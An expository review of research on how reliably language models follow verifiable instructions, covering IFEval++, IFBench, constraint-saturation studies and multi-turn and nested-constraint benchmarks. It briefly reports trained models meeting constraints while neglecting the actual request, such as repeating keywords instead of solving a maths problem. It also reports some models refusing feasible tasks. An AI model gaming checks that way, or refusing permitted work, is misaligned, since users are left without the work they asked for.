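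In November 2023, GPT-4 met 83.57% of IFEval's constraints under strict scoring. Its task-level pass rate, the share of prompts on which it met every constraint, was 76.89%. By 2025, GPT-5 reached a task-level rate of 95.9%, and some models with two billion parameters scored above 80%, so IFEval no longer distinguishes well between strong models. Developers have also known its 25 constraint types since 2023, and several have produced training data for them, so a high score could reflect practice with the test.

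### Ten versions of each prompt

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested this by adding nine variants to each of the 541 prompts. One original prompt requests a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Its variants are of three kinds, with three of each:

- Rewording: the prompt requests "a blog-style article" on the same subject, still of at least 400 words.
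- Added requirement: the prompt also specifies plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program ignores this addition and checks only the original constraint.
- Changed constraint or task: the post should now have around 450 words. Where a constraint has nothing to adjust, as with JSON format, the task changes instead.

The expanded test is called IFEval++. Only the rewordings keep the meaning the same. The third kind tests whether the output changes when the meaning does, which is also part of understanding an instruction.

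The main measure, reliable@10, is the share of groups in which the model passes all ten prompts:

reliable@10 = (groups with ten passes out of ten) / (all groups)

A model can have a high average accuracy and a low reliable@10. Suppose it answers 100 groups of ten prompts and fails 50 of the 1,000 prompts. Its accuracy is 95%, but its reliable@10 depends on how the failures are spread across the groups.

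| Where the 50 failures fall | Accuracy | reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|
| all ten prompts in each of 5 groups | 95% | 95% |
| at random | 95% | about 60% |
| one prompt in each of 50 groups | 95% | 50% |

In the first case, the model fails the same five requests in every version, so the variants make no difference. The middle figure is 0.95 to the tenth power. In the last case, the model can handle every request, but half of them fail in one version.

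Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. The next table gives results for four of them under strict scoring. The three middle columns show how often a model passed the original and all three variants of one kind.

| Model | Original only | With rewordings | With added requirements | With changed constraint or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
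| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Every group counted in the last column is also counted in the first, so the difference between the two is the share of groups in which the model passed the original but failed at least one variant. For GPT-5 this is 17.5%, but it passed the original and failed a reworded version in only 5.5% of groups. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 3.2%. Rewording therefore caused fairly few failures in the strongest models of 2025, at least for these familiar constraints. They failed more often when the request itself changed, even slightly.

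The models that did best on the original prompts were not always the most reliable. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10.

#### How much of the drop comes from the variants

Some failures would occur even if the prompt stayed the same, because a model that samples its tokens at random can pass once and fail the next time. To estimate how often this happens, Dong and colleagues gave four models each original prompt ten times. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten attempts on 85.6% of prompts, compared with 71.0% when the ten attempts used different variants of the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.0% and 58.8%, against an accuracy of 87.6% on the originals. Repetition alone therefore lowered Qwen3-8B's score by more than half as much as the variants did, but Llama's by less than a third as much. The comparison is rough because the test with variants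 used no random sampling.

Faulty prompts could also lower the scores. If 1% of the variants were impossible to satisfy, about 9% of groups would contain at least one, and even a perfect model would fail those groups. Dong and colleagues screened the variants with GPT-5-mini, which detected 2,997 of 3,000 prompts they had deliberately damaged. This makes a large error unlikely, although accidental faults may be harder to detect than deliberate ones.

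Some variants are also harder. For example, "around 450 words" leaves less room for error than "at least 400 words". But difficulty doesn't easily explain one result from a separate test, in which Dong and colleagues varied the word limits in 48 prompts and gave them to Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" caused many responses to fail, although any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. The model wrote roughly the right length in many cases, but a trivial change in the number could produce a much worse response.

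#### Whether familiar prompts work better

Dong and colleagues measured how predictable each prompt was to a model, which is a rough measure of how closely the prompt resembles the model's training data. If models succeeded by matching familiar text, they should do better on more predictable prompts. Predictability identified the prompts a model would pass about as well as guessing did, scoring 0.497 for Qwen3-8B and 0.529 for Qwen2.5-7B on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model's own confidence rating did little better, while a linear probe on its activations scored about 0.76.

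This is evidence against a crude version of the pattern-matching view. But a prompt's predictability depends on its subject and length as well as the wording of the constraint, so a prompt about an obscure subject could be hard to predict even if its constraint is very familiar.

Training results fit the pattern-matching view better. Dong and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca slightly reduced its reliability, but training it on further variants of the IFEval prompts raised its reliable@10 from 34.8% to more than 45%. They had removed only exact copies of the test prompts from this data, so the remaining training prompts closely resembled those in the test.

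### Why a small change in wording can matter

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause inside the model. For two prompts with the same meaning, let h₀ and h₁ be the model's activations in one layer. Let g be the gradient, a list of how much the logarithm of the next token's probability changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. If the two activations are close, then

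log p₁ − log p₀ ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The size of this difference can't exceed the length of g times the distance between h₀ and h₁. So a model could become insensitive to wording by bringing prompts with the same meaning closer together as it processes them. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts instead grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the gradient shrank too slowly to offset this.

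The product of the gradient's length and the distance is only an upper limit on the difference in log-probability. With an invented gradient length of 0.05 and a distance of 70, the log-probabilities could differ by up to 3.5, which would make a token about 33 times as likely under one wording as under the other. But if the change in activation is at right angles to the gradient, the approximation predicts no difference. The approximation also becomes unreliable at large distances, which are the ones that matter here. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's activations to the same length before comparing them, but the distances for Llama are unscaled, so they would grow even if the activations only became longer.

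They also set the difference between the two activations to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This shows that the difference matters, but making two states identical should make the outputs more alike. The experiments used models with at most four billion parameters and mainly multiple-choice questions.

These results don't rule out a stable representation of the task. Two activations can be far apart and still share the part from which Bigoulaeva and colleagues' probe identified the task. However, Sadrieh reports that Aissi and colleagues (2025) found that models group prompts internally by shared words more than by meaning. Both findings could be true if activations encode many things besides the task, including details of the wording that later layers can still use.

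Some of what looks like sensitivity to wording is also a reasonable response to a vaguer request. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions and had a model write ten variants of each. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had steadier scores across wordings, and a linear fit accounted for 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but the scoring itself produces part of the relation. An average near the maximum leaves little room for variation, and a single failure among eleven answers lowers the average and increases the spread.

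They found that the steadier prompts often used precise technical terms and explicit directions, and gave "Validate function parameters" as a more robust alternative to "Check the inputs". Rewriting prompts along these lines reduced variation by 40.7% on a coding task. But the two example instructions differ in meaning. "Check the inputs" could mean checking their types or checking whether their values make sense, so a model that responds to meaning might well answer it in several ways. Some variants also deliberately added vagueness or unrelated background, so the experiment tested more than wording.

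### Training models to ignore wording

Training on several wordings of each instruction improved average accuracy more than any other method Sadrieh compared, but it did not reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent. He tested four models from two families. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the particular combination of wording and example, and on two tasks the share was above 70%. A wording that helped with one question could hurt with another, so developers could not solve the problem by finding a single best prompt.

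During training, each wording produces a gradient that would raise or lower each parameter. Sadrieh found that for 57% of parameters, at least two wordings produced gradients in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which cancels out about a fifth of their size.

His method, Prompt-TIES, reduces this cancellation. It discards the smallest changes, determines for each parameter whether the wordings favour an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. For example, suppose three wordings would change a parameter by +3, +2 and −1, and all three changes are large enough to keep. The ordinary average is about +1.33, while Prompt-TIES ignores the −1 and gives +2.5. A related method, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random instead of by size and enlarges the remaining ones to compensate.

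Applying these methods to all of a model's parameters nearly halved the variation for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Two earlier kinds of training, which directly reward similar outputs or similar internal states for different wordings, worked less well because their gains did not carry over from the training data to the test data.

The conflicting gradients are weak evidence that the model learns a separate procedure for each wording, because some disagreement is inevitable. If the gradient directions were random, two wordings would disagree on half of the parameters and five wordings on about 94%. Sadrieh also reports that the gradients for different wordings were fairly similar overall. The stronger evidence is that much of the sensitivity to wording remained after training on many paraphrases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning naturally produces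 one response procedure per meaning.

### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

A model trained on all 25 constraint types in IFEval could follow them however they are worded and still fail on a new type. To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. It has 58 other constraint types, all checkable by code, in 300 prompts based on unreleased user requests. Examples include writing two statements for every question, making every nth word French, and using every standard punctuation mark at least once. They wrote another 29 types for training, so that no training type appears in IFBench.

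Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 scored below 50%, far below typical scores on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints. A person new to both tests would also find it harder to keep a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions than to avoid commas.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of familiarity. They trained a model on the same constraint types as IFEval but with different numbers. For example, when the constraint limited the number of sentences, training used values from 20 to 40 and the test used values from 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on the same test than one trained on the test range, so the test's difficulty can't explain the gap. Some of what the model learned was tied to the numbers in its training data. Training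 on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) adds indirect evidence that practice with particular requirements matters. Tuning on a smaller, higher-quality part of a dataset improved scores on knowledge and answer quality, but tuning on the full dataset still gave the best IFEval results. The paper's proposed explanation is that following constraints depends more on the data's coverage than on its quality. Since the full dataset also has more examples, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of quantity.

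### How far training on constraints transfers

Pyatkin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on checkable constraints, including 29 new types and the 25 from IFEval. Because the models had practiced IFEval's constraint types, gains on IFBench are the measure of transfer to types they weren't trained on.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
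|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (before its own reinforcement learning) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |

The three tuned models gained between 14.6 and 27.9 points on types of constraints they had not been trained on. The base models had no earlier scores because they lacked a chat template. They scored even higher than the tuned models, but Pyatkin and colleagues also had them write out their reasoning before answering.

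Transfer to new constraints was uneven. The Tülu model's pass rate rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about words and from 35.2% to 64.3% on format, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting. Pyatkin and colleagues had designed the training types to give models practice in skills they lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting, so training had already covered many of the skills that the new test constraints required.

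A model can also score well on familiar constraints but poorly on unfamiliar ones. In a separate comparison of training methods, the Tülu model scored 89.65% on IFEval but only 30.6% on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints.

Leaving whole categories of constraint out of training lowered the IFEval score most when the category was length or keywords, and hardly changed it when the category was capital letters or format. The small changes could mean that training on other constraints transferred to these, but the Tülu model already met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints before this training, so it had little room to improve on them.

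#### Worse answers

Meeting more constraints sometimes made the answers worse. In one example, the prompt combined a maths problem about the price of flowers with requirements to write at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include four other words and highlight six sections. The trained model repeatedly wrote the required words in bold and didn't solve the problem.

This was part of a wider decline. Ignoring the constraint and judging only how well responses answered the request, GPT-4.1 rated the model's responses from before training as better. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures general helpfulness, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Yoon and colleagues found the same trade-off in other models in 2026.

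Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a second model that scored the whole response. A response that met a constraint received an extra point if this score was high enough, and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 without the correction. The IFBench score before training was 25.5, so about three quarters of the gain was lost. They describe the loss in instruction following as slight, which is true on IFEval (86.1) but not on IFBench. The corrected run may also have been shorter, which could explain part of the difference.

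Training a model to follow constraints can teach it to put the constraint ahead of the request. This would help with any constraint, including new ones, without improving the model's understanding of what a new constraint means. The model would still need to interpret the constraint, but it may already have been able to do that before the training. If so, much of the gain on new constraints fits the view that pretraining supplies the ability and later training changes when the model uses it.

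### Later reports of transfer

Peng and colleagues trained models for *VerIF* on five kinds of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. The models' scores improved on most of IFEval's categories, which the researchers interpret as generalisation to unseen types. But "format" is broad enough to include several of those categories, and scores improved more on the kinds of constraint used in training. This is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than results from IFBench, which has separate lists of constraint types for training and testing.

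*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model learns from partial failures. Suppose that a prompt has five constraints and a response meets three. The method keeps this failed example and adds a successful one by pairing the same response with a version of the prompt that omits the two unmet constraints. The response is then rewarded under one instruction but not the other, which encourages the model to attend to the difference between the instructions, because the response alone no longer predicts the reward.

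The method raised the IFBench score of Llama-3.2-3B from 23.8% to 30.4%, of Qwen2.5-7B from 26.2% to 35.8%, and of Qwen3-4B from 29.9% to 40.5%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded each response for the share of constraints it met reached 26.6%, 31.6% and 36.9% on the same data. Scores on maths and other reasoning tests mostly changed by no more than about two points, which suggests the models did not lose general ability. These tests don't measure whether answers to the constrained prompts remained good.

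Again, gains were much larger on familiar material. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 35.8% to 84.9% on MulDimIF, a test that shares a source with some of the training data, but by only 6.6 points on IFBench. Even the IFBench gain may not come entirely from transfer, because Zhang and colleagues also added program-generated constraints to the training data, and some of these could resemble IFBench's. They measured GPT-4.1 at 39.5% and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 34.7% on IFBench, so these 2025 models still failed most of its prompts without special training. Newer models may do better.

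### What would separate learned patterns from meaning

Training on one set of constraint types improved performance on the different set in IFBench, which would not happen if models had only memorised templates. The gains are still consistent with a broader version of the pattern-matching view, in which a model learns reusable associations, such as "at least" with adding more of something, or a required word with inserting it somewhere. Such a model could meet many new constraints built from familiar parts but would do worse on unfamiliar numbers and skills, which is roughly what happened. A model that used meaning but had limited skill at counting could produce similar results, so the overall amount of transfer can't show which explanation is right.

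A better test would control for differences in difficulty. Researchers could divide new constraints into two sets, train a separate copy of a base model on each set, and test both copies on both sets. If each copy outperformed the other on the set it was trained on, the gap would measure the effect of familiarity, because every constraint would be familiar to one copy and new to the other.

They would then test the constraints from the set that each copy had not seen, using three kinds of prompt:

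- Paraphrases that avoid the usual keywords. "Let no sentence run past its tenth word" would replace "use at most ten words per sentence".
- Pairs that share nearly all their words but require different outputs, such as "use at least three commas" and "use at most three commas".
- Rules that depend on a definition in the prompt. For example, the prompt could define a "blue" word as one that begins with a vowel and then prohibit blue words. A second version would define it as one that ends with a vowel.

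A model that relies on learned associations should lose accuracy when the keywords disappear, give similar responses to both members of a pair, and perhaps avoid words about colour. A model that uses meaning should follow each change, even if it sometimes miscounts. The definitions are especially useful because the model could not have already learned to associate the word "blue" with vowels.

When scoring responses, researchers should subtract the rate at which responses meet each constraint by accident, measured on the same requests without the constraint. They should also count only responses that still answer the request, so that a list of repeated keywords doesn't pass. If the copies followed the paraphrases, pairs and definitions equally well for trained and untrained constraints, that would be strong evidence that they use the meaning of the instructions. If they followed them only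 for trained constraints, the transfer measured on IFBench would look much more like a collection of reusable habits.

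## How success falls as constraints are added

A model that meets a constraint 95% of the time seems reliable. But if a request has five such constraints and failures are independent, the model will meet all five only 77% of the time, because 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. In general, when constraints 1 to k have pass rates p₁ to p_k and fail independently,

P(all met) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

A model would need to pass each constraint about 99% of the time to meet ten at once in nine responses out of ten. Most prompts in IFEval and IFBench have one or two constraints, so scores on those tests are weak evidence of how a model handles longer lists.

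A model could fail a long list of constraints because it misreads some of them, or because it understands them all but can't follow them all while writing. The product rule applies in both cases. Testing each constraint alone could help distinguish the two explanations, since a misread constraint should fail there too.

### Up to twelve constraints

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how performance changed as the number of constraints increased from 1 to 12. Her benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, uses 36 types of constraint that a program can check, such as an exact word count, an acrostic, a ban on digits, or sentences that each have more words than the last. A prompt might ask for a short essay about renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar",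 "carbon" and "wind".

Randomly chosen constraints are often impossible to satisfy together. For example, a five-letter acrostic needs exactly five sentences, but three paragraphs of at least two sentences each need at least six. A compatibility check rejected about 32% of combinations of four constraints and 98% of combinations of twelve. Fifteen models answered the remaining prompts, along with a separate set of deliberately impossible ones.

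The constraint-level pass rate, the share of single constraints met, fell steadily. Averaged over the models, it closely followed

rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added constraint reduced it to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The task-level pass rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

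The table gives constraint-level pass rates, in percent, for five of the models. The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which each model passed fewer than half of its tasks.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Passes under half of tasks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
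| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |
| average of all 15 | 70.7 | 55.7 | 40.7 | 29.2 | – |

Success fell below half for twelve of the fifteen models at three constraints or fewer. For some models, part of this decline came from running out of output tokens. Most models had a limit of 4,096, and some used much of it on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with that limit and second with a limit four times as large. In a later experiment, raising only the output limit meant that DeepSeek V4 Pro's success fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

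The checkers also make mistakes. The ordered-list checker missed some valid layouts, and in an audit of near misses it had wrongly failed about 27% of the sampled responses to that constraint. An earlier version of the benchmark penalised models for comments about their own work, such as a closing note that the essay avoided the letter "j". Vasileva fixed most of these problems before the final analysis.

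### Near misses

The checkers also give each response a partial score. If the prompt asks for exactly 50 words, a 48-word response fails the constraint but scores 0.96. The difference between the average partial score and the pass rate varied widely by constraint. When every word in the response had to be different, models averaged a partial score of 78.6% but passed only 28.4% of the time. The difference was about 2 points for including required words and 0.2 points for reproducing a set of objects and relations as JSON.

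Vasileva calls this difference the comprehension-maintenance gap, on the theory that a high partial score shows the model understood the constraint and a failure shows the model didn't follow it throughout. As the list grew, pass rates fell more for constraints with larger gaps (ρ = −0.58). They also fell about twice as fast for constraints on structure, such as the number of sentences, as for constraints on wording. That fits the idea that the hardest requirements for models are those they have to track from start to finish.

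A high partial score doesn't always show that a model understood the instruction. If the instruction forbids a certain letter or words longer than eight letters, an essay written without it would still score high, because most of its letters and words would comply anyway. A high partial score is better evidence of understanding when the constraint is something like "exactly 50 words", because an essay written without that instruction would probably be much longer.

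### Testing the independence claim

Vasileva argues that failures are nearly independent, so success at the task level collapses only because many small risks multiply. To test this, she measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraints, where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means the two constraints always fail together. The average was 0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. Most of the highest values came from constraints that depend on the same feature of the output. For example, the exact sentence count and the acrostic had a correlation of 0.50, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both. Only one pair had a correlation below −0.05, so prompt writers can't do much better by choosing constraints that go well together.

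With eight constraints, models met each one 40.7% of the time on average. If every constraint had that pass rate and the results were independent, models would meet all eight only 0.08% of the time. They did so 5.7% of the time, more than 70 times as often.

Part of the difference comes from averaging over unequal models. Suppose one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets 20%. Their average is 50%, which gives a pass rate of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, on eight-constraint tasks. But the first model would pass 16.8% of those tasks and the second almost none, so their average pass rate would be about 8.4%. Raising each of the fifteen models' rates to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for most of that.

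Weak correlations between constraints matter more than they seem to, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. A beta-binomial model can estimate the effect. It assumes that all the constraints in a task share one underlying pass rate, and that this rate varies between tasks just enough to produce a correlation of 0.067.

| Assumption | Share of eight-constraint tasks passed |
|---|---|
| independent failures, one average pass rate | 0.08% |
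| independent failures, each model's own pass rate | 1.5% |
| the same, with a correlation of 0.067 within each model | 2.7% |
| measured | 5.7% |

Differences in difficulty between constraints can raise the average success rate further, but only if easy constraints tend to appear together. If half of all constraints have a 90% pass rate and half have a 10% pass rate, responses meet both constraints in a random pair 25% of the time on average, the same as if every constraint had a 50% pass rate. If each prompt instead contains two easy constraints or two hard ones, the average rises to 41%. The compatibility check rejected about 82% of eight-constraint combinations, which may well have left some prompts with unusually easy sets.

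Some failures also affect the whole response. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on possible tasks were refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the tags marking its final answer in about 27% of responses, so the program also scored its reasoning, and most constraints failed at once. For a given constraint-level pass rate, more responses meet every constraint when the failures are concentrated in fewer responses.

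In Vasileva's own comparison, the success rate at eight constraints was about 4 percentage points higher than it would be if constraints were met independently, close to the difference between 1.5% and 5.7%. She also reports a 26-point surplus at one constraint, which can't come from meeting constraints jointly. It apparently arises because she uses each constraint's pass rate averaged over all list lengths, which is too low for short lists.

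Independent failures also can't explain why the constraint-level rate falls as constraints are added. If every model had kept its single-constraint pass rate, independent failures would give a task-level rate of about 15% at eight constraints, ten times the 1.5% implied by the lower rates. So adding constraints lowers joint success both by adding chances to fail and by making each constraint harder to meet. The weak correlations are evidence against conflicts between particular pairs of constraints, but each added constraint could still slightly lower performance on all the others.

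### When no response can meet every constraint

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no response could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". No model passed any of them, so the more useful result was which constraint each model met.

When a required word contained a banned letter, models included the required words 73–100% of the time and avoided the letter at most 7% of the time. The results were nearly the same when the contradiction appeared among up to eight constraints. When one constraint banned digits and another required them, models followed the ban 84–91% of the time.

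Vasileva describes these as the models' priorities, which may be too strong for the banned letter. Models avoided the letter only about half the time even when it was their only constraint, while they almost always included required words. A model that attempted both constraints without prioritizing either would therefore usually include the word and fail to avoid the letter. The digit result is harder to explain this way, because a text either contains digits or doesn't, and models nearly always produced the same outcome. Some of the other comparisons rest on only three prompts each.

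### Planning, self-correction and repeated attempts

Vasileva tested whether models fail because they write without a plan by asking GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan first, and comparing the results with prompts that had the same output budget but no request for a plan. On average, constraint-level rates fell at almost the same pace, multiplied by 0.952 for each added constraint with planning and 0.948 without. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with a plan, falling below half at seven constraints instead of eight. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the plan every time, so their results can't be explained by ignoring the request.

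Next, she had the same three models check and revise their responses. This raised the task-level pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and made no difference for Claude Opus 4.7.

She also let three other models try each task five times and counted the task as passed if any attempt met every constraint. If a model passes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is

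1 − (1 − p)⁵

If five attempts at a task were independent, a model with a 30% chance of passing on each attempt would pass at least once 83% of the time, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva measured were 22 to 24 points, so models tended to fail the same tasks again, even though the five texts were almost always different. Repeated attempts allowed only one or two more constraints before the pass rate fell below half, and they are practical only if a program can identify the successful response.

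### Constraints spread over a conversation

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested shorter lists of constraints in a more natural setting. In its 1,245 program-checked tasks, a simulated user works with an assistant over four to ten turns and adds one to three of IFBench's constraints along the way. The evaluated model sees the whole conversation and writes only the last response, which must meet every constraint.

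The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The next table shows the results by number of constraints.

| | 1 constraint | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level, average of 14 models | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| Constraint-level, average of 14 models | 33.4 | 40.1 | 37.6 |
| Task-level, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 |
| Task-level, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 |

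With three constraints, most models passed about a third as often as with one, and this fraction hardly depended on how strong the model was. The two Gemini models passed about half as often. As in Vasileva's results, all the models passed more often than they would if meeting one constraint were independent of meeting the others, by an average of 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making all of their constraints hard to meet.

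#### The effect of keeping only solvable tasks

Xu and colleagues found that, unlike in Vasileva's experiment, the constraint-level rate didn't fall as constraints were added. They conclude that additional constraints don't make each one harder, but their task selection could hide such an effect. They kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 met all of its constraints in at least one of up to eight attempts. A task with three hard constraints is much less likely to pass this filter than a task with one.

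Suppose half of the candidate tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of meeting each constraint, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A task is kept if at least one of eight attempts meets all its constraints. With one constraint, nearly all the easy tasks and 57% of the hard ones are kept, so hard tasks make up about 36% of those kept. With three constraints, an attempt meets them all 12.5% of the time on an easy task and 0.1% of the time on a hard one, so 66% of the easy tasks and under 1% of the hard ones are kept. Almost every kept task is then easy, and the average constraint-level rate among kept tasks rises from 35% to 50%, although no constraint became easier.

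The rise in pass rate from 33.4% with one constraint to 40.1% with two looks like a selection effect of this kind. Xu and colleagues later rebalanced the tasks to include more of the rarer constraints, which also changed the mix of tasks. So their results don't rule out the loss per constraint that Vasileva measured, and the pass rate at three constraints is probably higher than it would be for three random constraints. The filter makes the low scores more informative, because models are failing tasks that a strong model solved at least once.

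#### Reasoning

Turning on reasoning, where a model writes out its work before answering, raised the pass rate of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 22.3% to 37.6%. The 9-billion-parameter version improved from 16.0% to 28.0%, passing more tasks than the model three times its size did without reasoning. GPT-OSS 120B passed 12.7% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 23.1% at high effort. With reasoning on, the Qwen models produced 5,300 to 6,100 tokens per response instead of about 700.

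This is consistent with Vasileva's finding that planning didn't help. A long chain of reasoning can contain several drafts, each checked and corrected, while a plan is written before the text. She also held the output budget fixed, while reasoning in these tests used far more tokens. In the main ComplexIF results, reasoning was on for the proprietary models and off for nearly all the open ones, so those scores can't show which group follows constraints better under equal conditions.

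#### Semantic instructions

A second set of 1,471 tasks covers semantic instructions, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide or staying within a stated scope. Each task has a list of yes-or-no requirements, and language models judge most of them. The evaluated models met 90.6% of these requirements but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks. Tasks have an average of 6.8 requirements, so even a low failure rate per requirement can cause many tasks to fail. Pass rates fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three requirements to 28.3% for those with 15 to 20.

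The higher scores don't necessarily mean semantic instructions are easier. A program fails a response that is one word over the limit, but a judge deciding whether a tone is playful enough may accept a fairly weak attempt. Many responses would also meet some semantic requirements, such as not disparaging competitors, without the instruction.

Scores also depended on the judge. Given the same responses, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% on average, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. The three judges ranked the models almost identically, but all three agreed on only 90.2% of the judged requirements. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because each judge passed about 90% of requirements. Corrected for chance, agreement between pairs of judges was 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues therefore average the three judges' scores and advise comparing models only when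 the same judges scored them.

### Where a constraint applies

A count of constraints doesn't distinguish between a list for one paragraph and a list spread over a long report. In *LIFT* (2026), Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues separated the two. In some tasks, models wrote a document from an outline, with constraints attached to particular sections. For instance, a section about the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships had to be in German and use "tournament" at least three times. In other tasks there was no outline, and every constraint applied to the whole document.

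GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on the sectioned documents and 0.71 on the others, although the sectioned ones had far more constraints. It still scored 0.91 on long documents with the most constraints per section. These scores are weighted shares of constraints met, so they don't show how quickly the chance of meeting every constraint falls as constraints are added. If failures were independent, a model that met each of 20 constraints 96% of the time would meet all 20 in only 44% of documents.

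Goldstein and colleagues also measured how a section's score changed when they added constraints elsewhere but left its own unchanged. Each step up in the number of constraints lowered the section's score by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, but by only 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3. Strong models seem able to meet one section's requirements and then move on, whereas they have to keep following a whole-document requirement until the end. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5 nano did better on whole-document constraints (0.71) than on sectioned ones (0.59). The two kinds of task also came from separate generation runs, so their scores aren't on quite the same scale.

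#### Nested constraints

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) nests constraints inside one another. In one example, the response must be a JSON object with a headline and a list. The headline must contain "report" and "policy" and be at most 60 characters long, and the list must have exactly three items of at most 15 words each. Such nesting is common in real applications, appearing in 68% of 606 prompt templates that specified an output format and came from public software projects.

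The benchmark has 600 prompts with up to three levels of nesting. To check a constraint, a program first has to find the part of the response that the constraint applies to. If the outer structure is broken, every constraint inside it fails too, so these failures cannot be independent. The best of seven models passed slightly over 50% of prompts, and accuracy fell sharply as nesting got deeper. However, deeper structures generally have room for more constraints, which may explain part of the decline.

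#### Position in the prompt

Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found that a constraint's position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models met it. She contrasts this with Zeng and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that changing the order affected performance by up to 25%. Both results could be right, because models might follow a list better when its hardest constraint comes first, even if being first gives a constraint no advantage on average.

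In ComplexIF, a constraint's position in the conversation also mattered little, as models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those stated just before the final response. Xu and colleagues tested only conversations of four to ten turns, so it is unclear whether models miss early constraints more often in much longer ones.

### Constraints that displace the task

Models that meet more constraints can do the task itself less well, as Pyatkin and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues also found. When Vasileva required code blocks, 82.4% of the responses that passed contained only empty ones, including every passing response from GPT-5.5. Nothing in the prompt specified what the code should do, so empty blocks were a reasonable way to comply.

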